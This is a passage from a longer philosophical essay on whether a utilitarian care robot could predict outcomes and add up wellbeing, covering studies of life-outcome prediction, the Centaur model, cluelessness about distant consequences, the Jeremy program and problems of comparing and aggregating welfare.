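Predictions were also poor for a much larger set of outcomes from the same study, which suggests that the six were not unusually difficult. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

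Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height at 15, with an R² of 0.62, and household income, with 0.53. But complicated models added little. For the median outcome, the chosen model's R² was only 0.01 higher than a single-variable model's. Even for height, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at nine did about as well as the best model. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and say that newer ones, such as models pretrained on many kinds of table, could do better.

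A Dutch competition did include newer methods. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how well 147 researchers in the competition predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained on population registers covering about four million people, and others on a survey of about a thousand. One entry fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written out as text. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes such a method, which uses records like the dates when people joined and left each household.

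The competition used the F1 score, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicted with the share of its predicted births that happened. A perfect score is 1. On the same register data, the language model scored 0.57 and the best conventional method scored 0.59. The best survey model scored 0.76, but births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to reach. After adjustment for this difference, predictions from the survey were still at least as good as those from the registers.

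Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children. A model using only their answers scored 0.64, while one using basic facts such as age, education and whether they had a partner scored 0.25. Even a care robot with years of data about its patient may therefore learn more by asking her what she plans to do.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a perfect model could have done. They simulated the chance events in conception and pregnancy and got a ceiling between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. These events therefore explain only some of the errors. Better data might remove some of the others, but some could come from chance events the simulation left out.

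### Centaur and the next choice

Models do better at predicting choices in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The participants did tasks such as choosing between slot machines or memorising letters. The data also include moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

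Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. It typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original Llama. (These are geometric means, converted from log-likelihoods.) On logical reasoning problems, which the researchers had left out of its training, Centaur gave 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

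In these tests Centaur could see the participant's earlier choices. Such a record helps a robot predict the responses of a patient it has known for months, but it helps less in her first week of a new treatment. When a model must produce a whole series of choices itself, its early mistakes can affect its later choices. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations for three kinds of experiment and found that Centaur's behaviour resembled people's. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, called Centaur a significant step but concluded that it is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

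Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

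The criticism matters for a care robot because a model that has picked up regularities without their causes may fail when circumstances change. The robot doesn't need a theory of the mind if its predictions are right, but the daughter's decision to leave a meeting differs in many ways from a choice between slot machines, and Centaur's results don't show which of these differences matter.

### Being right on average and right about her

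A language model can also fill in a questionnaire as though it were, say, a 45-year-old daughter with a full-time job. A researcher who repeats this for a thousand invented people has a simulated survey. The survey may be accurate about the group but of little use for predicting any one member's response.

A simulation that is worse at predicting individuals can be much better at predicting the group's average. Suppose 60% of real carers would want a robot to ring them at work. A simulation that answers "yes" at random 60% of the time gets the average right, but it matches only 52% of individual carers' answers on average. Answering "yes" for everybody matches 60% of individuals but puts the average at 100%.

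Predictions of experimental results have the same limitation. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of patients will take their tablets after an immediate reminder and 60% after an hour's wait. The immediate reminder might help 10% of patients and put nobody off, or it might help 40% and put off 30%. The averages would be the same in both cases.

A hospital that has to use one policy for thousands of patients can rely on averages. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate averages well even when individuals vary widely. A robot with one patient can also use them, because expected utility requires only a probability. If every patient had a 0.7 chance of taking the tablet, a forecast of 0.7 for each would have an R² of 0, but no forecaster could improve on it without further information.

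A machine can therefore still calculate expected utilities when R² is low, but its figures will be much the same for everyone, so it will usually recommend the same action unless the stakes differ. If the reminder helps 40% of patients and puts off 30%, the robot will remind all of them, which is the best it can do with what it knows but the wrong choice for the 30%.

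## Consequences in the distant future

Act utilitarianism counts all the effects of an action, however far in the future they occur. Without discounting, saving a life 500 years from now matters as much as saving one tonight. Therefore, when the care robot chooses between phoning the patient's daughter and waiting an hour, the totals it compares include effects on people who will live long after everyone in the family has died.

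Some utilitarians have assumed that these distant effects are too small to matter. J. J. C. Smart compared them to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' difference is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child does is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

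A phone call that brings the daughter out of a meeting early can have the same kind of effect, and the effects spread with each generation. If everyone has two children and no two descendants have children together, one child has about a million descendants in the twentieth generation, roughly 500 to 600 years later.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who is said to have rescued a boy from drowning in the Danube. According to Kühberger, the boy was Adolf Hitler. If the story is true, a brave and kind act had terrible consequences, and so did every earlier act without which Kühberger would never have been born.

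### Lenman's argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used these facts to argue against consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument in nine steps. The first five are roughly these:

1. Acts that change who is born usually have vast effects that nobody can trace.
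2. Many of the most serious acts obviously change who is born, and a very large number of trivial acts lead to such changes.
3. The foreseeable effects of all these acts are therefore a tiny part of the whole.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.

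The remaining steps of the argument apply this to the Holocaust. Starting it changed the identities of a huge number of people born later, so if consequentialism is true, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. But anyone can tell that he did, so consequentialism must be false.

A consequentialist can resist the argument by counting fewer things as consequences. People often treat someone else's free choice as breaking a chain of causes. For example, they don't usually say that a shop caused a stabbing by selling the knife. Excluding effects that depend on other people's choices would remove most of the distant effects from the total, but MIT OpenCourseWare's notes suggest that it may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism. The reasons for sending food to famine victims don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine.

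Another response accepts that people are clueless but denies that this counts against the theory. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real external world. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues similarly that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether anyone can reliably track it. These replies may answer the objection to the theory, but they don't help a robot decide whether to make a phone call.

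### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show that the good and bad side effects of an act will almost certainly not balance over the centuries. Suppose an act has 100 independent side effects, each with an even chance of adding or subtracting one unit of wellbeing. On average, their total will be about 8 units away from zero. With a million side effects it will be about 800 units away, and with ten billion about 80,000. This distance grows more slowly than the number of effects, but it soon exceeds the benefit of one old lady crossing the road safely.

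A better reply is that the unknown effects cancel in expectation. Suppose action A is 10 units better than action B in its foreseeable effects, and the difference in their unforeseen effects follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one million units. The probability that A turns out better is then about 0.500004, so anyone who judges acts by their actual results has almost no idea which is right. But A's expected advantage is still 10 units, because the unforeseen difference averages zero.

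The choice is like picking between two sealed envelopes that may each contain millions of pounds, after someone has added £10 to the first. The first envelope is barely more likely to hold the larger sum, but there is no reason to pick the second. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes make the related point that one life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

However, no one could ever confirm from results that this is good advice. On the same figures, an agent who always chose the act with the better foreseeable effects would need to make about 40 billion separate choices to have a 98% chance of better results overall.

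### The case for assuming symmetry

The reply works only if the mean is zero. If A's unforeseen effects were 20 units worse on average, B would be better by 10 units.

Greaves argues that the mean is zero in cases like the road crossing because the possibilities come in matching pairs. For each conceivable story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If each story in a pair has probability p and the dictator would do D units of harm, both choices have an expected loss of p × D. The difference between them is zero whatever the values of p and D, so the agent doesn't need to know them.

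Lenman objects that this assumes the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no more evidence for one than for another. The problem is that the results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. In Greaves's example, a person is about to take a book from a shelf, and each book has a cover of a single colour. The chance of red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten different colours, including red.

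The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose the robot knows only that the daughter's 40-mile drive will take between one and two hours. If every time is equally likely, the chance that she arrives within 90 minutes is 1/2. But her average speed must be between 20 and 40 miles per hour, and if every speed is equally likely, the chance is 2/3.

Many philosophers have abandoned the principle because of such paradoxes. Greaves replies that they refute only the unrestricted version. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to be tossed should surely give heads a probability of 1/2. She adds that statisticians analysing medical trials usually start from "flat" probabilities, so anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restricted principle.

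The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because with enough patients in a trial, most starting probabilities lead to nearly the same conclusion, whereas no data about the dictator will arrive in time. The matching stories are a better reason to accept symmetry, since each story, unlike the colour of a book, has one obvious counterpart.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the road crossing simple cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. She is more worried about complex cluelessness, which arises when three things are true of a pair of actions:

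- There is some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of the first would tend to be substantially better.
- There is also some reason to think that those of the second would be.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators have ranked it highly by estimating how many deaths of young children the nets prevent. But a child who survives may later have children, and parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the nets save 1,000 children. If parents respond by having 700 fewer babies, the population grows by 300 at first, and if they have 1,200 fewer, it shrinks by 200. The studies that Mogensen reviews reach different conclusions about whether the fall in births fully offsets the lives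 saved.

Even if researchers knew the effect on population, they might not know whether it was good. A larger population puts more strain on the natural world, but it may also produce more inventions. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that when foreign donors pay for health services, governments may do less to provide them and citizens may demand less.

A care robot's manufacturer could face reasons for and against selling the robot to a million households that don't cancel out. The robots might keep patients out of hospital and free nurses for other work, or they might lead families to visit less and governments to train fewer nurses. Keeping the robots off the market has no equal tendency to reduce family visits, so the manufacturer can't ignore these effects as it could ignore a single phone call's effects on who is born.

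Many ordinary decisions have this structure, including which degree to take and whether to have children. Greaves observes that most people make them without feeling paralysed, so she allows that the discomfort some donors feel about charity may have another explanation.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes. Even helping someone across a road might have systematic effects, such as making waiting drivers more or less patient. If so, an agent would need a reason to ignore those effects as well.

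### Choosing between a wish and a net

In his 2021 paper, Mogensen applies complex cluelessness to a choice that many people find easy, between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. In 2018, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that someone who wants only to do the most good, and counts everyone equally, need not prefer donating to the Against Malaria Foundation.

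He first argues that the long-run effects matter far more than the direct ones. He cites Nick Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people could live in the future. Buying nets could affect that risk by changing population, economic growth and technology, but nobody knows whether it would raise or lower it.

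Second, he argues that the evidence is too poor to support a single probability for such effects. A rational agent might instead use a range of probabilities. As a simplified example with illustrative figures, suppose a donation to the nets does 100 units more direct good than the wish. The donation's long-run effect is either 1,000 units of further good or 1,000 units of harm, and the wish has no long-run effect.

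| Probability that the long-run effect is harmful | Expected advantage of the nets |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | +300 |
| 0.5 | +100 |
| 0.6 | −100 |

The third step is the maximality rule, under which an agent prefers one action to another only if the first has the higher expected utility for every probability in the range. If the evidence allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent prefers neither charity and may give to either. If the evidence narrowed the range to between 0.4 and 0.5, the agent would have to prefer the nets.

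The argument therefore depends on how wide the range should be. Mogensen admits that he can't prove it must be wide enough, and relies largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual ranking of charities is correct, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports it without understating how much we don't know. Switching to charities that try to improve the distant future directly may not help, since there is little good evidence that they achieve their aims.

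Preferring neither charity is also different from finding them equally good. If two options are exactly equal, a small bonus to one makes it better. But adding 10 units to the nets in the example only changes the worst figure from −100 to −90, and the agent still has no preference. A programmer who made the machine treat every undecided case as a tie would be assuming, without evidence, that the options are equally good.

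### Keeping to one probability

On the orthodox view in decision theory, a rational agent assigns a single probability to each possibility, even when there is little evidence. A machine that assigns a probability of 0.5 in this example calculates an expected advantage of 100 units and buys the nets. Greaves grants that this view may be right.

A problem that Mogensen takes from Adam Elga gives it some support. Suppose a machine represents the chance of rain tomorrow as a range from 0.3 to 0.7, and is told in advance that it will be offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the day is dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. But the expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so the maximality rule allows the machine to decline the first and then the second. If the machine used a single probability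 of rain, whatever its value, it would accept at least one of the bets.

Mogensen calls the appeal to ordinary expected utility the "Naïve Response", because he thinks it requires more precision than the evidence can support. In the charity example, a machine that uses a probability of 0.54 will buy the nets, while one that uses 0.56 will pay for the wish. Both have followed the rules correctly, and there is no available evidence that either number is better.

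Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, reports that some people doubt that ranges of probability create a new kind of decision problem. To try to convince them that the problem is real, he offers a formal account of cluelessness that doesn't rely on such ranges. If his approach succeeds, giving a machine precise probabilities won't be enough to eliminate cluelessness.

### A doctor with a million options

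Even an agent who accepts single probabilities still has to find them. Feldman (2006) argues in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that utilitarians who turn to expected utility to make their theory practical have made it harder to use.

He starts with a case from Frank Jackson. Dr. Jill has a patient with a nasty disease. Drug B will certainly cure him but with some side effects, an outcome worth +75. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely, worth +100, and the other will kill him, worth −100, but she can't tell which is which. Doing nothing is worth −50. The best act is to prescribe whichever of A and C is the complete cure. But the expected utility of each is 0, so maximising expected utility leads her to prescribe B, which seems sensible.

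Feldman then considers what a real doctor would have to do to calculate expected utilities. He found at least 24,000 prescription drugs in the United States, and with different doses and combinations she has well over a million options. For him, an outcome is a complete way the world might go after her choice. In one of his examples, an aspirin prescription leads by a series of accidents to the birth of someone as bad as Hitler. She has no number for the value of that outcome or for its probability given her evidence. Calculating expected utility requires her to consider everything each option *might* cause, while calculating actual utility would require her to know only what each option *would* cause.

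Feldman also says the patient would be dead before she finished the arithmetic. This part of his objection doesn't apply to a computer, but a computer would still need the values and probabilities.

Greaves replies that Feldman demands too much, because comparing two acts requires only the difference between their expected utilities. In the earlier example, A was 10 units better than B, although nobody knew the total for either. This is a good answer when the unforeseen effects cancel out by symmetry, but it doesn't help with the bed nets, where those effects make the difference itself hard to estimate.

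Some utilitarians suggest using rough estimates when exact ones are unavailable. Feldman responds that if guessing is acceptable, they could just as well ignore expected utility and guess which act has the best actual results. Dr. Jill's case suggests otherwise. If she guesses which drug is best, she prescribes A or C and has an even chance of killing her patient, whereas if she roughly estimates expected utility, she prescribes B.

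### Rules of thumb for clueless agents

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, look for a way to make everyday decisions without solving the problem of distant consequences. An agent who tries to take the distant future into account may be unable to decide anything, which they call decision paralysis, or may have to put an unreasonable amount of effort into every small choice, which they call decision-making demandingness.

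Thorstad and Mogensen's solution is to distinguish substantive rationality, which roughly concerns whether the chosen act is right, from procedural rationality, which concerns whether the agent chose it sensibly. A clueless agent can choose sensibly by using heuristics, or simple rules of thumb. A care robot might consider only the effects on the patient and her family over the next month and pick the option that looks best. They argue that heuristics produce effective decisions without demanding too much of the agent.

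A forum comment called *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* questions whether this success would extend to the distant future. A hospital can check whether a one-month rule works well over a year, but it can't check the rule's effects over 500 years. The rule is easy to defend for a phone call, where the remaining effects are symmetrical, but harder to defend for the manufacturer with a million robots to sell, because it leaves out the effects on family visits and nursing that could decide whether selling them is a good idea.

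### What a faster computer could change

More computing power could reduce part of complex cluelessness. A machine could combine the studies of child deaths and birth rates, simulate many possible populations over several decades, and search for side effects that human evaluators missed. With better data, this might narrow a range of 0.4 to 0.6 enough to rank one charity above another.

The robot could not predict who will be born because of tonight's phone call. That would require measuring the movements of everyone involved almost to the second, and small errors would grow as they do in a weather forecast. But if the effects are symmetrical, the robot can skip this prediction, because they contribute zero to the difference in expected utility.

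A faster machine also could not choose starting probabilities where there is no evidence for them, or decide whether a larger population is better. Suppose two machines have the same perfect forecast, in which the bed nets add a million people whose lives are worth living but less happy than average, and nobody else is affected. The nets raise total wellbeing and lower average wellbeing, so a machine built to maximise the total would buy them and one built to maximise the average would not.

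## Measuring and adding up wellbeing

Even if the care robot could predict exactly what each of its actions would lead to, it would still have to give every outcome a number for each person affected and add those numbers together to choose an action. In the early 2000s, a program named Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, added such numbers.

### A program called Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program based on hedonistic act utilitarianism, which equates wellbeing with pleasure minus displeasure. The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then rates the effect on a five-level scale from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable" and marks it as very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. Jeremy converts the levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers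 for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total.

Suppose a carer enters the robot's four options, with these invented ratings:

| Action | Patient | Daughter | Nurse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remind her | −1 × 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Wait an hour | +1 × 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Phone her daughter | +1 × 0.5 | −1 × 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
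| Alert a nurse | −1 × 0.5 | 0 | −1 × 0.8 | −1.3 |

Jeremy would recommend waiting. The calculation takes twelve multiplications and eight additions, which the carer could do by hand. The hard part was making the 24 judgements in the table, such as how much the daughter would mind leaving her meeting, and the carer made all of them.

The ratings leave out how long each effect lasts. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a version of the calculation that includes this:

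total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Jeremy's users estimated all three quantities themselves. Adding duration can reverse the result. Suppose the phone call would cheer the patient up for two days and bother the daughter for a tenth of a day, while waiting would give the patient one pleasant hour. Phoning then scores 1 × 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, and waiting scores about 0.03.

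Another problem is that the five-point scale limits how much one person can affect the total. In the 2006 version, the limit is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 in either direction. If an action would very probably leave one person in agony and very probably give three others some mild pleasure, Jeremy calculates a total of 3 × 0.8 − 1.6 = 0.8 and ranks the action above doing nothing. A wider scale would fix this case, but someone would have to decide how many mild pleasures equal an agony.

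Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version of Jeremy might follow the theory better than people do, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. They added that it must have the data a person would need. An advisory program can ask its user for that data, but a robot alone with the patient at night can only ask the patient, who may not want to talk.

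### Eighty billion operations

The arithmetic is easy even for the world's whole population. Stenseke considers a version of the Golden Rule in which a machine checks how each action would affect everyone else's preferences. With two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, this takes 2 × 5 × 8 billion = 80 billion operations. A utilitarian sum over the same figures would take about as many. A computer doing a billion operations a second would finish in 80 seconds, and if each figure took up one byte, the data would fit on a large memory card.

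Collecting the data is harder. At one minute per answer, a single interviewer would need about 152,000 years. Ten million interviewers working day and night could finish in under six days, but few of the people interviewed could say how a stranger's choice would affect them. Stenseke's count assumes that the machine already knows these effects perfectly, though he says such knowledge may be difficult to attain even for small groups.

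### Pleasure, preferences or a list of goods

Before measuring wellbeing, a designer has to decide what it is. The podcast Clearer Thinking describes three traditions. Hedonists say wellbeing is feeling good, and preference theorists say it is getting what you want. Objective list theorists say some things are good for people in themselves, whether or not people enjoy or want them. Typical lists include health, knowledge, friendship and control over one's own life.

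Pleasure and getting what one wants usually go together, since people tend to want what they enjoy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* gives exceptions, such as a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling and someone who declines to enter an "experience machine", an imaginary device that would simulate a lifetime of bliss. The essay's author guesses that his own selfish preferences match his pleasure about 90% of the time.

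The care robot could easily encounter one of the exceptions. Suppose it can accept the patient's refusal to take her tablet, try to persuade her, or hide the tablet in her jam without her ever finding out. The table shows, with invented figures, how the three theories might rate her wellbeing.

| Action | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences | Objective goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept her refusal | 2 | 5 | 3 |
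| Talk her round | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Hide the tablet in jam | 5 | −4 | 1 |

Giving her the drug in jam produces the most pleasure, because she gets the benefit without an argument. But she wants to decide for herself what she swallows, and the jam frustrates that preference even if she never finds out. Persuading her to take the drug does best on the objective list, since she gets her health and still makes the decision. So even with perfect information about her, the robot could do any of three things, depending on which theory its designer chose.

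Each theory also needs different evidence. A hedonist robot must estimate how a person feels from their face, voice and answers. A preference-based robot can learn from what the person chooses, which is perhaps why some writers favour this theory for machines. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* argues that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise and much more likely to have intuitively bad results.

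But choices are imperfect evidence even of preferences. If the patient refuses the tablet because she has mistaken it for one that once made her sick, she doesn't want to go without her heart drug. The designer could make the robot satisfy the preferences she would have if she knew the facts, but nobody can observe those. An objective list avoids this problem, but someone other than the patient must decide what belongs on it and how to weigh health against independence.

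### Which beings count, and for how much

A designer has to choose more than a theory of wellbeing. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, point out that consequentialism has numerous "free variables", quantities and options that the basic idea leaves open and on which people's intuitions conflict. They see this as a serious challenge to building moral machines on consequentialist principles. They also think that a machine built to implement a theory raises special problems that the theory's human supporters don't. One likely problem is that the machine may follow the theory even when it recommends something appalling, whereas a human supporter will often ignore it.

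One free variable is how much animals count. Suppose a care home has mice. Poison would kill 40 of them painfully, and each death would be 5 units of harm if a mouse counted as much as a person. Live traps would spare the mice, but the extra work would do the staff 10 units of harm. If w is the weight of a mouse compared with a person, the poison does 40 × 5 × w = 200w units of harm, so the traps are better if w is above 0.05.

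No sensor can measure w. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so weighting by neurons gives a w of about 0.0008, which makes poison the better choice. Someone who thinks a mouse in agony suffers as much as a person in agony would set w to 1 and choose the traps. A designer may also be unsure whether mice feel anything. If w is 0.1 when mice feel pain and zero when they don't, a 30% chance that they do gives an expected weight of 0.03, and an 80% chance gives 0.08. The better action then depends on whether mice are conscious, which biologists and philosophers have not settled.

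The designer could ask the public instead. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that researchers trying to align AI systems with human values tend to combine people's views, often implicitly. But there are several ways to combine them. If 60% of people say that a mouse's weight is 0 and 40% say 0.2, the majority view favours the poison, while the average, 0.08, favours the traps.

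Utilitarians must also choose how much weight to give suffering. Most let pleasure make up for an equal amount of pain, but negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering. Animal Ethics explains that a weak version of this view may allow some minor suffering for the sake of a huge amount of pleasure, while a strong version may rule this out completely.

Adding up individual utilities is itself a choice. According to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), computer scientists use the sum as a measure of social welfare, "often without reflecting" on other ways to think about social good. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* gives the example of humiliating one person for everybody else's pleasure. If the victim loses 500 units and a thousand onlookers gain one each, total utility rises by 500, so the humiliation counts as an improvement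 by this measure.

Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. A simple way is to take the square root of each person's wellbeing before adding. Suppose one policy gives two residents 16 and 0 units, and another gives them 7 each. The plain sums are 16 and 14, so a utilitarian picks the first policy. The sums of the square roots are 4 and about 5.3, so a prioritarian picks the second. Both kinds of sum are equally easy for the machine to calculate.

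Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) holds that the classical utilitarians counted the present population and the children who would actually be born, but not hypothetical extra people whose existence might raise the total. Many later utilitarians do count these hypothetical people, and disagree about whether to maximise total or average wellbeing.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that this disagreement becomes simpler when a choice leaves a very large population unaffected. Suppose eight billion people have an average wellbeing of 5, and a policy would add a million people at 3. The average falls by a million × 2 ÷ 8.001 billion, or about 0.00025. Because the unaffected population is so large, the divisor hardly changes from one policy to another. A machine that maximises the average will therefore rank policies almost as if it added up each new person's wellbeing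 minus 5. Ranking policies by that sum is called critical-level utilitarianism, in which a new person improves the world only if their wellbeing is above a critical level, here 5.

This makes the calculation easier, because the machine needs only the average of the background population, not eight billion figures. But it still needs a figure to subtract. Subtracting 5 gives the policy a value of −2 million, while subtracting nothing, as a total utilitarian would, gives it +3 million.

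### Comparing one person's wellbeing with another's

Suppose the designer has chosen to satisfy preferences, counting the patient and her daughter equally. The robot can measure how strongly each of them prefers one outcome to another by offering them gambles. It gives the patient's best outcome a value of 1 and her worst a value of 0. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed phone call and a gamble with a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst, the phone call gets a value of 0.6.

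| Outcome | Patient | Daughter | Sum | Sum if the patient's values are tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The daughter visits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| She phones | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| She does neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the first sum, the daughter should phone. But the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, like the numbers a thermometer assigns to freezing and boiling. If the patient's values ran from 0 to 3 instead, the patient would make the same choices in every gamble, but the new sum would imply that the daughter should visit. Their choices therefore can't show which scale is right.

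The British economist Lionel Robbins raised this doubt in the 1930s, arguing that no observation can test whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. He accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but he thought they relied on a value judgement, not on science. The measurement problem that Gips described raises the same doubt for robots.

The economist John Harsanyi gave two answers in the 1950s. The first was that people compare wellbeing by imagining themselves in another person's circumstances, with that person's tastes and history. Harsanyi regarded the comparison as an uncertain judgement of fact, because people's different reactions to the same event have causes, such as their bodies and upbringing. A nurse who has looked after hundreds of patients may be quite good at making such comparisons.

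Harsanyi's second answer was a theorem. He assumed that the preferences of each individual, and of society as a whole, between gambles follow the standard rules of expected utility. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

The proof uses a gamble in which a fair coin decides between two outcomes. Each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two outcomes, and society's expected utility is the average of its own two utilities. By the second assumption, society's utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. The formula that converts this list into society's utility must therefore give, for the average of any two lists, the average of the results for each list. The same holds for weighted averages when the odds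 are not even. Only a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added, meets this condition.

The theorem supports adding but doesn't establish the weights. Tripling the patient's values and dividing her weight by three leaves every total unchanged, so the theorem fits both columns of sums in the table equally well. To choose between them, the robot still needs the comparison that Robbins doubted, and only Harsanyi's first answer addresses that.

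Amartya Sen objected that values obtained from gambles may not measure wellbeing. A patient who hates taking risks will demand a very high chance of a visit before she gives up a guaranteed phone call. Her phone call might then get a value of 0.9, even if she would enjoy it no more than a bolder patient whose call got 0.6.

Peter Diamond objected to the assumption about society. Suppose two residents have equal claims to one free hour of a nurse's time. Expected total wellbeing is the same whether the hour goes to the first resident, goes to the second or is decided by a coin toss, but many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. A utilitarian can reply that being treated fairly is part of the residents' wellbeing, in which case the robot has to measure that too.

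More recent theorems don't remove the need for comparisons either. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025) consider a planner choosing between future populations, each described by how many people are in each position in life. If the planner's ranking of populations meets three simple conditions, each position can be given a number so that adding up the numbers for everyone in a population produces the same ranking. But the planner must already have the ranking, and the model assumes that people in the same position are interchangeable.

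A designer could decide that everyone's values run from 0 to 1. This would treat the worst thing that could happen to each person as equally bad, despite looking impartial. If the daughter would lose only an evening's television and the patient might have a stroke, the patient's scale should be longer.

The robot may not need an exact comparison. In the table, the visit beats the phone call if the patient's scale is more than 1.75 times as long as her daughter's. An observer who thinks it is two to five times as long can recommend the visit without narrowing the range. Robbins's doubt is most serious when the stakes are similar in size and the people are very different, or when the beings are as different as a person and a mouse.

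### The cost of asking

Even if everyone's answers were comparable, a machine might have to ask too many questions. Suppose a care home has thirty weekly extras, such as a walk, a haircut or an hour of music, and each can go to only one of two residents. The value of an extra can depend on what comes with it, since a haircut may be worth more in a week with visitors. As with the thirty salad ingredients, there are over a billion possible bundles, far too many for a resident to value one by one.

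The robot needs only the best way to share out the extras, not all those values. But Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that finding the best allocation can still require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

Suppose, for example, that each resident is satisfied with any sixteen or more extras and dissatisfied with any fourteen or fewer. With exactly fifteen, a resident's satisfaction depends on which fifteen they get, and we can't infer from one set whether another would satisfy them. Both residents can be satisfied only if some set of fifteen suits the first and the remaining fifteen suit the second. There are 155,117,520 ways to choose fifteen extras from thirty, and perhaps only one of them satisfies both residents.

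In the worst case, the residents have to communicate information equivalent to at least 155 million yes-or-no answers, however cleverly they summarise their wishes. With 32 extras, the minimum rises to about 601 million. As with the questions to the oracle, neither a faster computer nor a proof that P = NP would reduce it.

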